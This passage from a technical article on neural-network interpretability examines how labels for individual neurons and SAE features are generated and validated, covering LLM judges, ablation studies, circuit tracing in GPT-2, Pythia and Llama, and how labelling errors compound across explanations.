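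They applied this to neurons in three models. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B had about five descriptions on average, while those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B had between two and three. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10, bringing it to between 0.39 and 0.66. Even a correlation of 0.66 leaves more than half of the variation in activation unexplained.

The main comparison tests the full method against the same method without rewriting, so it shows that feedback helps but not that several descriptions predict better than one. A longer list also covers more text, which can raise its score on activating passages while making it too broad. A stricter test would use random tokens to compare the list with a single description of the same total length. The final score should also use new text, because descriptions revised on the same passages in every round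 can fit quirks of those passages.

The number of descriptions also depends on the clustering, so finding five groups doesn't prove that a neuron has five roles. The method starts with the highest activations, so it would probably help little with N1831 or Balogh's other neurons, which fire mostly at moderate levels.

### Labels from natural language autoencoders

All these methods take a label from text that activates the neuron or feature. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a way to translate the activations themselves into words. One part of the autoencoder, the verbalizer, turns a list of activations into a description, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activations from the description alone (Anthropic, *Natural language autoencoders*). Training the two together rewards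 accurate reconstruction. The descriptions also became more informative during training, but accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every statement in them is true.

A 2026 proposal uses the verbalizer to label SAE features. For each of the passages that activate a feature most strongly, the verbalizer describes the model's activations at the token where the feature peaks. A language model then looks for what the descriptions have in common. This could produce a more abstract label than the words in the passages suggest. But each description covers everything active at that token, so what the descriptions share may come from other features that tend to be active at the same time.

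In a small trial, detection scores were close to chance both for these labels and for labels from the top five passages. The proposal's author first saw this as a failure of the method, then questioned the test. Detection measures only how well a label matches the text that activates a feature, and some features are easier to understand by what they lead the model to write. The author now suggests sorting features by type before labelling them and judging labels by how useful they are for a particular task, such as tracing how a model arrives at an answer.

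EleutherAI had already found such a case. A feature in a Pythia model activated on function words and punctuation with no clear pattern, but the tokens it promoted most were "her", "she" and "herself". A label such as "promotes female pronouns" would do badly in detection even if it were correct. Such a label still needs to be tested, but with a different method, such as asking the judge to predict which tokens the feature promotes.

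In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) insert a single SAE feature's direction into a language model whose later layers they trained to describe such directions. Inserting only one direction avoids mixing features. The method also worked on features outside its training set and on separately trained SAEs. It labels a new feature without using passages that activate it, so a researcher can save all of those passages for testing the label. If the training labels came from top-activating passages, the descriptions could still inherit those passages' biases.

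### Whether a language-model judge is independent

EleutherAI used Llama-3 70B both to write most of its labels and to score them. This is less circular than comparing two names, because the scores depend on whether the model's predictions match the feature's real activations.

Still, two copies of a model may interpret a vague label in the same unusual way. If "discourse coherence" leads both to look for formal prose, the label could score well while misleading a person who takes it literally. The copies may also share weaknesses. GPT-3.5 doesn't directly receive the letters in its tokens, and most of the errors Huang and colleagues found in its test sentences involved labels about form, such as spelling. They checked those labels with a program instead.

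The risk is greater when the model also writes the test passages. For the "stop" feature, EleutherAI points out that a model might write only sentences with "don't", so the test would miss that sentences with "won't" also activate the feature. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that such tests favour narrow labels, because the generated text can leave out much of what activates the neuron.

Using a different model as the judge helps somewhat. Llama and Claude gave similar detection scores in EleutherAI's experiments, and scores from models of different sizes were correlated, though some models gave higher scores than others. But models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes, so people should also judge a sample, without seeing the activations or the model's answers.

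A judge can also do well without using the label, for example by guessing that unusual words activate most neurons. Researchers can measure this by giving the judge a wrong label, as EleutherAI did with random explanations. For each of Balogh's seven neurons, the strictest test uses the other six neurons' labels as the wrong ones. The judge would predict N1831's activations from "discourse coherence", then from "sequential structure", "argument structure" and the rest. If the labels contain no information specific to their neurons, each neuron's own label should give the best predictions about one time in seven. There would be reason to prefer N1831's label only if it consistently predicted better than the other six on new text.

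## Whether the model uses what the label names

A label can pass every test described so far even if the model does not use what the label names. Those tests use taggers, SAE features and judges to compare a neuron's activations with text, without changing anything inside the model.

People often run together the three claims that a label can make, about response, effect and use, but each needs its own test:

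| Finding | Test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron's activation follows the category | Record activations on new text | Whether the activation changes any prediction |
| The neuron's output changes predictions about the category | Read the output weights, or raise the activation and see which tokens gain | Whether the effect matters at normal activations |
| The model needs the neuron for the category | Remove the neuron and compare the damage with that from removing others | What the neuron computes |

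### Labels for what a neuron promotes

In the last layer, a neuron's effect on the next token is close to simple arithmetic:

change in a token's score ≈ a × (w_out · u) / s

Here a is the neuron's activation, w_out is its list of output weights, u is the token's list of numbers in the output vocabulary, and s is the number by which the model's final normalisation divides the hidden state. Suppose, with invented weights, that one unit of activation adds 0.4 to the score of "are" and subtracts 0.3 from the score of "is". An activation of 2 then raises the score of "are" relative to "is" by 1.4, which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about four.

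Gur-Arieh and colleagues, whose 2025 paper described the feature that links business to war, argue more generally for labels based on output. They propose either comparing the feature's direction with the output vocabulary, as in the formula above, or amplifying the feature and listing the tokens that become more likely. Both methods take less computation than searching a corpus for activating text. Combining this evidence with activating text gave the best predictions of both what activates a feature and what effects it has.

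The formula leaves out later layers, so it is less reliable for neurons early in the model, whose output those layers transform. Amplification includes the later layers, but raising an activation to 20 when it never exceeds 5 in ordinary text may make the model do things it would never normally do.

Six of the seven consensus neurons in GPT-2 Small have such similar output weights that their lists of promoted tokens would largely repeat one another. One remedy is to subtract the average of the six sets of weights and examine what is left. If every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.6, about a third of each neuron's squared output would remain. Support for a label such as "argument structure" for N1245 would have to come from that third, because the rest doesn't distinguish the neuron from the other five.

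### Plural detectors in Pythia

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) cover all three findings in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, a study of subject–verb agreement. They gave Pythia-1b, a 16-layer model, pairs of openings such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". Using both automatic ranking and hand selection, they identified 18 neurons and one attention head that carry most of the information about grammatical number along one route through the model.

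Ten of the neurons act at the subject, and they activate mainly on plural nouns. Their average activations are between 1.0 and 3.6 on plurals, between −0.12 and −0.08 on singulars, and near zero on words that aren't nouns. Six of the ten distinguish plural from singular more strongly than any other neuron in their layer. However, the neurons might be detecting the ending "-s" rather than plural nouns. Yao and colleagues wrote 95 of the 447 noun pairs by hand and found the rest by looking for words that end in "-s", so a neuron that detects that ending would give nearly the same results. "Children", a plural without the ending, and "bus", a singular with it, would be useful test words.

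The other eight neurons act where the model predicts the verb, and they show why a neuron's activation and its effect need separate tests. One neuron in layer 14 has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones, and its output weights promote "are", "were" and "have". A neuron in layer 15 has a similar pattern, 1.36 and −0.05, but it makes the correct verb less likely. Someone who looked only at activations would probably give both neurons the same label. Five of the eight neurons work against agreement in this way, and removing all five makes the model's preference for the correct verb 25% stronger.

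To test need, Yao and colleagues measured the agreement gap G, the average logarithm of the odds in favour of the correct verb. They replaced the activations of the whole circuit with their averages, which is called mean ablation. They also swapped in the activations from the other sentence of the pair:

necessity = (G − G after ablation) / G

sufficiency = (G − G after the swap) / (G − G for the other sentence)

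The gap was 3.48, or odds of about 32 to 1 for the correct verb. Mean ablation cut it to 0.76, or about 2 to 1, so necessity was 78%. A researcher who only counted correct answers might have missed much of this damage, since odds of 2 to 1 still favour the correct verb. The swap moved the gap from 3.48 to −2.29. The other sentence's own gap was −3.48, so sufficiency was 83%.

They also ran the reverse control, leaving the circuit alone and replacing the activations of all the other neurons in the same layers and positions with activations from other sentences. The gap stayed at 3.54 even when those sentences had a subject of the opposite number. This is strong evidence that the 18 neurons and the head matter for agreement in a way that their neighbours don't.

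The evidence is about the group, though. When Yao and colleagues changed only neurons at the subject, starting with those their method ranked highest, they had to change about 31 to reach 50% on both measures. Another attention head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about grammatical number. The circuit worked on 80 sentences from Wikipedia, but when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", sufficiency fell from 83% to 42%. "Responds to plural nouns" is therefore a well-supported label for each of the ten neurons, but the evidence doesn't establish that the model needs any single one of them for agreement.

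### Wasserstein neurons and grammar

An earlier section left open whether models rely on the small negative activations that GELU and SiLU produce. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested this by intervention. They look at the pre-activation z, which is the neuron's value before the activation function is applied.

They choose neurons by the shape of the distribution of z. For each neuron, they collect z over the test portion of WikiText-2, rescale the values to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and measure the Wasserstein distance to a standard bell curve. In its simplest form, this is the average distance the values would have to move to form a bell curve. A neuron with a bell-shaped distribution scores 0, and one whose z took only two values, equally often, would score about 0.54. The neurons with the highest scores are called Wasserstein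 neurons. The selection uses no grammatical information, so a later link with grammar can't come from the way the neurons were chosen.

These neurons also tend to produce very different values of z for similar inputs. Kong and colleagues measure this by dividing the difference in z between two tokens by the distance between their inputs, after rescaling both. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the top 1% of neurons on this measure are mostly the same as the top 1% by Wasserstein distance.

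The token pairs that a neuron separates most can suggest a label for it. In the second MLP of Pythia 1.4B, neuron 5176 separates mostly function words, for example "for" from "the". In eight of its top ten pairs, both values of z, the input to GELU, are negative. GELU keeps part of such a difference unless both values are strongly negative, because it maps those close to zero. Other neurons in the layer separate "and" from other tokens, prepositions from determiners, or punctuation from everything else.

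Kong and colleagues used spaCy to tag the top 50 pairs for several of these neurons, then compared how common each tag was in the pairs and in the corpus. Depending on the neuron, determiners, prepositions, punctuation, numerals or verbs were heavily over-represented. This is the kind of association that lift measures, and it comes from a few neurons in one layer. A comparison with the corpus doesn't show how often ordinary neurons separate the same kinds of word.

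For the intervention, they took the top 1% of Wasserstein neurons in every layer and replaced each negative z with zero, leaving positive values alone. In Llama 3.1 8B this affects about 143 neurons per layer, or 4,600 in all. They used two controls:

- The random control applies the same change to an equal number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer.
- The perplexity-matched control applies it to the neurons with the lowest Wasserstein distances, and to enough of them to do the same overall damage. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing. Matching it took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B.

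The matched control is the more informative of the two. Any intervention that makes a model much worse will probably also worsen its grammar, so the question is whether grammar suffers more than expected from the overall damage.

Both grammar tests use pairs of minimally different sentences, one grammatical and one not. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. BLiMP has 67,000 pairs covering a wide range of constructions. TSE has about 350,000 pairs covering subject–verb agreement, reflexives such as "himself", and words such as "ever" that need a negative context.

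| Model | Test | Unchanged | 1% Wasserstein | Perplexity-matched | 1% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5% | 80.6% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

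On TSE, the accuracy of Llama and Mistral falls almost to chance, while the matched control slightly improves it. The losses on BLiMP are much smaller, between 2 and 5 points. In Llama, most of the harm comes from the early layers. Changing only the first four layers raises the error on words like "ever" by 20%.

The pattern in Llama reverses on eight benchmarks that don't test grammar, which cover science questions, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness. The Wasserstein intervention adds about 4 percentage points of error on average, and the matched control adds about 11. Averaging the published scores for Mistral gives a similar contrast, about 1 point against 8. In Qwen, each intervention adds about 2 points. The claim that these neurons matter specifically for grammar is therefore well supported in two models and weakly supported in the third.

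Kong and colleagues also compared Llama's surprisal on different kinds of tokens after the Wasserstein intervention and after the matched control. The Wasserstein intervention raised surprisal most, relative to the control, on determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles, and not on nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. They also reversed the sign of the negative outputs in the top 2% of neurons while keeping their size. Llama's perplexity rose from 6.5 to 2,277, so the model is very sensitive to the sign of these outputs as well as their presence.

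The matched control spreads its damage over forty times as many neurons in Llama, and the random control does far less damage, so neither does the same damage with equally few neurons. Grammar might simply be more sensitive to concentrated damage. A control with fewer neurons and a larger change in each would test this.

Even if the result is exactly right, it establishes a role for a group of thousands of neurons but doesn't confirm a label for any one of them. Neuron 5176 and the neuron that separates "and" are in Pythia 1.4B, not in the three models in the table, and nobody reports what happens when either is clamped alone. To test a label such as "determiners", a researcher would clamp only the neuron with that label and check whether surprisal on determiners rises more than it does when other neurons in the layer are clamped.

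N2600 in GPT-2 Small would be a good candidate for the same test, because more than a quarter of the tokens on which it is counted as firing probably have negative activations. Setting only those negative activations to zero would show whether they affect predictions about names and dates.

### Removing neurons from GPT-2 Small

The ablations in GPT-2 Small had much smaller effects. Balogh cites a result from his March preprint that zeroing N2123 changes perplexity by less than 0.1%, which is why he calls the routing program diagnostic rather than causal.

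An average over all tokens can hide a larger effect on a few. A 0.1% change in perplexity is a change of 0.001 in average loss. If the whole change came from the 11.3% of tokens on which N2123 is strongly active, the loss on each would change by about 0.009, and the probability of the correct next token would change by less than 1%. The effect could be larger only if removing N2123 helped on some tokens and hurt on others.

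Such cancellation does occur in this layer. Balogh divides the 20 neurons that are associated with the exception state into three groups and zeroes each group:

| Group | Neurons | Share of the layer's output when N2123 is strongly active | Change in perplexity when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core, including N2123 | 5 | 54% | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | 23% | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | 4% | −0.3% |
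| All three groups | 20 | 81% | +2.1% |

Zeroing the Core raises perplexity by 2.4% on tokens where few of the seven consensus neurons fire and lowers it by 0.4% on tokens where many do. Tokens where many fire are far more common, so the average change is only 0.2%. The table also shows that the size of a neuron's output is a poor guide to its importance, since the Core supplies more than half of the output but matters less than the Differentiators.

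The Specialists include N737, which Balogh labels a paragraph boundary detector. Removing the group slightly improves the model's predictions. N737 might still detect paragraph boundaries, because a neuron can respond to what its label names and still make predictions worse. Balogh gives margins of error for these figures but doesn't compare them with the effect of removing random groups of the same size, so the 1.3% for the Differentiators is hard to judge.

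The seven consensus neurons are not in this table. The nearest thing to a test of them is an experiment on 20 factual prompts. For each prompt, Balogh used integrated gradients to find the 20 neurons in layer 11 that contributed most to the answer. On average, 7.3 of these were among his 27 named neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance, and N2, N2460 and N2600 were each in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Zeroing the 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average, so they clearly affect the prediction, but on these prompts they make it worse. The experiment tests factual recall, so it provides no evidence for or against labels such as "clausal continuation".

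### Why a null ablation does not refute a label

Suppose neurons A and B both fire on plural subjects, each adds 3 to a signal, and a later layer predicts a plural verb whenever the total exceeds 2. Removing either neuron alone doesn't change the prediction, because the other still adds 3. If both are removed, the model stops predicting plural verbs for plural subjects. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the model depends on the pair and "plural subjects" is the right label for each.

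N2123 may be in a similar position. The five Core neurons fire on many of the same tokens, and all of them push the prediction toward function words such as "the" and "and". Balogh measures the overlap between two neurons as the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. This ranges from 0.998 for the closest pair to 0.91 for the least similar. The lower figure is barely above the 0.90 expected for two independent neurons that each fire 95% of the time, so not every Core neuron is a copy of the others. Zeroing all five has only a small effect, which suggests that much of the redundancy lies outside the Core. Balogh attributes this to the hidden state, which already contains the same push before the MLP adds to it.

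A null ablation is therefore evidence only against the claim that the model needs this neuron when everything else is working. The neuron may still respond to what the label names. To learn more, the researcher can remove the neuron together with its closest copies, measure probabilities instead of correct answers, and look only at the tokens to which the label applies.

A large effect from zeroing a neuron can also be misleading, especially if the neuron is almost always on. N2928 has an average activation of 0.79. Zeroing it removes roughly the same amount of output at nearly every token, so the model may do worse simply because it has lost a constant it relied on. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only the variation, which is what the label is meant to explain.

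### Neurons for who did what to whom

N1245's label, "argument structure", concerns semantic roles, such as the agent who performs an action. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, looked for neurons that are selective for such roles. They trained four small models on Wikipedia text and had them answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" by marking words in a sentence. They found the main directions of variation in the neurons' activations, kept those that separated the roles, and selected up to 20 neurons per layer that contributed most to them. Then they removed each role's neurons, trained the model on the question task, and measured its score on that role:

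| Parameters, without embeddings | Change in agent score | Change in time score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| 3.2 million | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| 18.9 million | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| 56.7 million | +14.4 | −4.9 |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that time neurons matter at every model size, while agent neurons go from helpful to harmful as models get larger. They suggest that larger models have redundant or interfering representations. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the changes are small in absolute terms. All the time scores are multiples of about 2.4 points, which would be the value of one answer if there were 41 questions about time. If so, the consistent effect of the time neurons is only one or two answers per model.

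The agent result has better support, because it was repeated on existing models with five seeds and random neurons as a control. In GPT-2 Small, removing the agent neurons lowered the agent score by 9.4 ± 2.1 points, while removing random neurons changed it by 0.1. In GPT-2 Medium, the loss was only 0.8 points. In Pythia, the loss shrank from 8.3 points at 70 million parameters to 1.5 at 160 million, and removing the neurons had no clear effect at 410 million.

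The two sets of experiments also test different things. The small models were trained after the neurons were removed, so they could learn to do without them. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the neurons were removed after training, which tests whether the trained model relies on them.

The GPT-2 Small result makes a label about semantic roles plausible for N1245, since some neurons in that model matter for finding the agent, but it doesn't show that N1245 is one of them. Redundancy could also explain why the effect shrinks in larger models. A bigger model may spread the same information over more neurons, so removing a fixed number per layer does less harm even if every label is correct.

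### A speech-verb neuron, weight by weight

Ablation can remove single weights instead of whole neurons. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this to small models in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. One of these models was trained on simple stories under a constraint that forced about 98% of its weights to zero, so each neuron has few inputs to examine.

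Neuron 2461 in layer 1 of this model has its highest values of z on verbs such as "announced", "whispered" and "said", and its lowest on "is" and "are". The obvious label is "speech verbs". The neuron has 86 nonzero input weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim removed the 20 strongest one at a time, measured how much the model's predictions changed at each token, and had a language model write a rule for where each weight matters:

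| What the weights do | Number of weights | Where they matter |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the neuron on speech verbs | 6 | "said", "whispered", "shouted" |
| Lower it on verbs of thinking | 3 | "thought", "believed" |
| Lower it on modal verbs | 1 | "would", "could" |
| Respond to punctuation | 7 | Commas and full stops between clauses |
| Respond to narrower patterns | 3 | "as", "called out", verbs of physical action |

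The label fits the neuron's strongest activations, but more than half of the examined weights do something else. Some of them seem to suppress the neuron's activation on words that resemble speech verbs. A list of top-firing tokens can't show this, because it leaves out the words on which the suppression succeeds.

Not all the rules are equally good. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim score a rule by removing the weight everywhere, restoring it only where the rule applies, and measuring how much of the lost performance returns:

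recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored under the rule − normal loss) / (loss with the weight removed − normal loss)

They also restore the weight only where the rule doesn't apply, which should recover almost nothing. The modal-verb rule recovers only 27%, so that row of the table is tentative. The method worked much less well on ordinary models. On new text, about 10% of the nonzero weights in the sparse story model had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same design and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. GPT-2 Small is also dense, so examining N2 weight by weight probably wouldn't give a readable result. Even a good rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

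A researcher can apply the scoring method to a whole neuron, so it is useful even where single weights are unreadable. For N2, the rule would come from the label, and the test would measure whether N2 matters on the tokens the label describes. A random rule that covers 85% of tokens recovers about 85% of the loss, so "a clause is continuing", which is true of most tokens, could score well just because it covers so many. For this reason, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject any rule that covers more than half of the text. "A clause begins or ends here" makes a fairer test because it covers far fewer tokens.

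The choice of ablation determines which part of the label the researcher is testing. Take a neuron with an activation of 0.8 on 88% of tokens and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.70. Zeroing it changes the activation by 0.8 where it fires and not at all where it is inactive. Mean ablation changes the activation by only 0.10 where it fires, but by 0.70 where it is inactive. If N2 is similar, mean ablation mainly tests whether the model uses its inactivity. Suppose clause boundaries made up 15% of tokens, and restoring N2 only at those tokens recovered 70% of the loss. That would be good evidence that the model uses N2's inactivity at clause boundaries, provided that few other neurons in the layer gave the same result.

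## What goes wrong when a label is taken as a fact

Balogh reports none of these tests for N2, yet other claims in his April preprint depend on names like "clausal continuation". People can come to treat a label as fact without anyone deciding that it is true. A researcher puts a tentative name in a table, then uses the table to write pseudocode or draw a diagram, and later readers cite the pseudocode or diagram as a finding.

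### From a table to a program

In March, Balogh put the names in a table under the heading "Semantic Role", with a warning in the caption. In April the heading became "Dimension" and the warning was gone.

The April preprint also presents the layer as a program. One line sets "consensus" to how many of the seven neurons fire, and the next sets "exception" to whether N2123 fires. In the conclusion, Balogh writes that the seven neurons detect normal language along distinct linguistic dimensions. That he found the same seven neurons again doesn't support this claim, because it replicates their selection without testing their labels.

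He then infers from the labels that all seven neurons fire together only when the text is both structurally predictable and referentially concrete, because six have labels about structure and N2600 is labelled "concrete reference". But he also reports that punctuation and function words dominate the tokens on which all seven fire. N2600 must fire on all of those tokens, and a comma is not a concrete reference. His conclusion doesn't follow, because either the label is wrong or the firing rule counts activity that the label doesn't describe.

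The program also doesn't show its thresholds. If a reader also used the seven neurons' 0.1 threshold for N2123, 70.9% of tokens would take the exception path instead of 11.3%.

The meaning of "consensus" also changed between the preprints. All seven neurons fired together on 25.9% of tokens under the March rule, which ignored negative activations, and on 38% under the April rule. The March counts also imply that N2 fired on about 32% of the tokens on which N2123 fired, compared with 78.3% of all tokens. Contrasts like this were the reason for the names "consensus" and "exception". An appendix to the April preprint gives the ratio between these two rates as 0.96 to 1.01 for what seem to be five of the seven neurons, so at the new threshold these neurons fire about as often when N2123 fires as they do overall. Balogh reports, however, that some opposition between the group and N2123 remains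 at every threshold he tried.

A neuron's number can mislead in the same way as its label. Balogh checked whether the pattern exists in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large by looking at the neurons with the same numbers as in GPT-2 Small. He notes in an appendix that these neurons are unrelated to the ones in GPT-2 Small, and he leaves a proper search for later. But in the main text he reports that the pattern does not replicate in larger models and discusses why. The test couldn't have shown this, because it looked at arbitrary neurons.

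### The agreement circuit and the case for neurons

A circuit is a set of model parts and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. Labels matter more in a circuit than in a table because readers join them into a story about how the model reaches its answer.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used openings such as "The secretaries near the cars" and measured m, the score of the correct verb ("have") minus the score of the wrong one ("has"). To test a circuit, they applied mean ablation to everything outside it and computed

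faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the model's whole preference for the correct verb. They also did the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping the rest, which should leave a value near 0.

About 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both measures, matching SAE features. Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they measured the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. Circuits built from those outputs needed about 100 times as many units.

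Neurons have other advantages. An SAE only approximates the model's activations, so its circuits include error terms that nobody can interpret. Its features can also split or absorb one another, and someone has to train it first. Arora and colleagues therefore argue that anyone proposing a new SAE method should compare it with plain neurons. Their case is strong and doesn't depend on labels, since the circuit would be just as faithful if the neurons were only numbered. But it doesn't solve the labelling problem, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

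For labels, they used descriptions from a 2024 project by Transluce, a research lab. A language model had written 20 candidates for each neuron, and the project kept the one that best allowed another model to predict the neuron's activations. Arora and colleagues then read the descriptions beside the top-activating examples for a 500-neuron agreement circuit. For some important neurons, the examples suggested a much better label:

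| Neuron | Automatic description | Label after reading the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, N4140, positive activations | Words indicating qualities or categories | Plural nouns in several languages |
| Layer 19, N12056, negative activations | Direct references to objects or concepts | Plural subjects in English |
| Layer 30, N11158, positive activations | Occurrences of "it" and "may" | The English pronoun "it", as a singular third-person form |

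The automatic descriptions of the first two neurons don't suggest any connection with agreement, so this check was worth doing. It is limited, though, because the new labels also come from top-activating examples and the readers already knew that the circuit handled agreement. The paper gives new labels for five neurons. It gives none for another neuron that ranks highly at the subject noun, whose description is about production processes in the chemical industry.

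### When the label fits the prompt better than the neuron

Arora and colleagues went further in a second case, on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons that contributed to the answer and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that matched those in an earlier Anthropic study of a different model. When they multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their names. Suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions.

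This is much better evidence than examples alone, but it supports the names only for these prompts. The "Dallas" group contains a neuron that responds mainly to Houston, and the "say Austin" group contains one for words ending in "un". Someone who used the Houston neuron as "the Dallas neuron" to study a different text would be relying on a name that doesn't match the neuron's description. The diagram also covers only 9% of the neurons in the circuit, chosen because their descriptions made sense.

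The opposite mistake is to discard a neuron because its label sounds irrelevant. On 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues looked for neurons whose contribution depends on the last digit of the sum. One neuron separated sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Its automatic description is about the conjunction "and" before lists. That description may well be accurate for ordinary text, but a researcher who relied on it would discard one of the best neurons for this task.

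### Labels made from other labels

Tools for annotating circuits now put labels on top of labels. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, a language model describes each feature and then sorts the descriptions into named groups, without going back to the text that activates the features. The paper compares these groups with human ones on 15 circuits, using two tests:

| Test | Human groups | Automatic groups of similar size | Chance |
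|---|---|---|---|
| Find the one feature description in ten that belongs to the group | 66.6% | 80.8% | 10% |
| Find the five passages in ten that activate a feature in the group | 81.8% | 81.7% | 50% |

The automatic groups look better only on the first test, which compares descriptions with another description, so a group of features with similar but wrong descriptions would pass it. The two kinds of group do equally well on the second test, which uses real activations.

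Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, point out that earlier circuit research relied on people's ad hoc reading of examples. They score a description by how well a language model can use it to predict how much each earlier token contributes to a group's activation and how much the group contributes to each possible next token. For eight groups from the capitals task, human and automatic descriptions had nearly the same average correlation on inputs (0.78 and 0.77), and the automatic ones did better on outputs (0.81 compared with 0.65). Because they keep the best-scoring of several candidate descriptions, testing those descriptions on new prompts would give a fairer estimate.

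They also found that, outside the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the eight tokens before a neuron's peak are not enough to explain why it is active. A person who reads only a few words around the peak may therefore miss the cause.

### How errors add up

Suppose an explanation has ten labelled nodes and each label is right with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are right is

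0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. For Balogh's seven labels it would be 21%, and for a program of 27 named neurons 0.2%. To have a 90% chance that ten labels are all right, each would need to be right 99% of the time. The 0.8 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured this probability for neuron labels in general.

The labels are unlikely to be independent, because they often come from one language model and one corpus and share the faults of both. Suppose that half of all explanations use a suitable corpus, where each label is right 95% of the time, and half use an unsuitable one, where each is right 65% of the time. The average is still 80%, and all ten labels are now right in 31% of explanations. But four or more labels are wrong in 24% of explanations, compared with 12% if the labels were independent.

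Dependence can also lower the chance that every label is right. If two neurons have the same role but a researcher labels them with different roles, at least one label must be wrong. This is a real possibility for the six neurons in GPT-2 Small that have similar output weights.

A label can also depend on what would make a neat story. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, the language model sees the prompt and the three most likely next tokens when it names its groups. If it has just read "Dallas" and "Austin", it might call a vague group "Texas" because that would link the two. The labels would then fit together well, but that would be weak evidence that each one is right.

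Some explanations can still hold when a few labels are wrong. An explanation with three steps, each based on three labelled neurons, might need only two correct labels per step. If each label independently has an 80% chance of being correct, the explanation holds 72% of the time, while all nine labels are correct only 13% of the time.

### The argument for falsifiable labels

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition. Their argument has roughly five premises:

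1. A claim about a network has scientific content only if some possible result would count against it.
2. Intuitions from simple cases fail in networks with many dimensions. In one or two dimensions, for example, most of a bell-shaped distribution lies near its centre, but in hundreds of dimensions nearly all of it lies in a thin shell far from the centre.
3. A vivid picture or a familiar word can make people feel that they understand a network, whether or not it describes the network accurately.
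4. Researchers who stop there assume, without checking, that their method reflects the model and that their examples are representative.
5. These assumptions have already led researchers to wrong conclusions.

They conclude that researchers should use intuition to form hypotheses, then test them with measurements, baselines and, where possible, interventions.

Saliency maps provide part of the support for the fifth premise. They highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determine a network's decision, but many of them looked nearly the same after researchers replaced the network's weights with random ones. The rest of the support comes from single neurons, where a label or picture encourages people to assume that it shows the neuron's usual behaviour, that the neuron has a distinct job, and that the neuron is typical of the network.

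Leavitt and Morcos cite several experiments against these assumptions. In one, neurons that strongly preferred one class of input were no more important to a network's accuracy than neurons with no clear preference. In another, removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a language model hardly affected its ability to detect sentiment. Removing a neuron can't show whether a network needed to learn such preferences, so they also trained networks with a penalty on class preferences. Accuracy stayed mostly the same and sometimes improved.

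This evidence is less decisive for labels about grammar. The penalty experiment shows that a network can work without selective neurons, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. Leavitt and Morcos also cite a language study in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. Their suggestion that single neurons may be a distraction now looks too strong, since the capitals neuron could change most answers by itself. The demand for falsifiable claims doesn't depend on that suggestion, and the capitals neuron supports it, because that result is convincing only because the experiment could have failed.

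They show how to turn a vague hypothesis into a strong one in stages. Applied to N2, the stages might look like this:

| Strength | Hypothesis | What is wrong or right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | N2 is fundamental to how GPT-2 handles clauses | No result could refute "fundamental" |
| Weak | N2 fires on some conjunctions | Almost any neuron that fires on 88.4% of tokens would do so |
| Average | Removing N2 makes predictions worse at clause boundaries | Removing many other neurons might do the same |
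| Strong | Replacing N2 with its average does more harm at clause boundaries than at similar tokens, and more than the same change to a clause-related mixture of neurons | It names a rival and a result that would favour the rival |

### Labels as search aids

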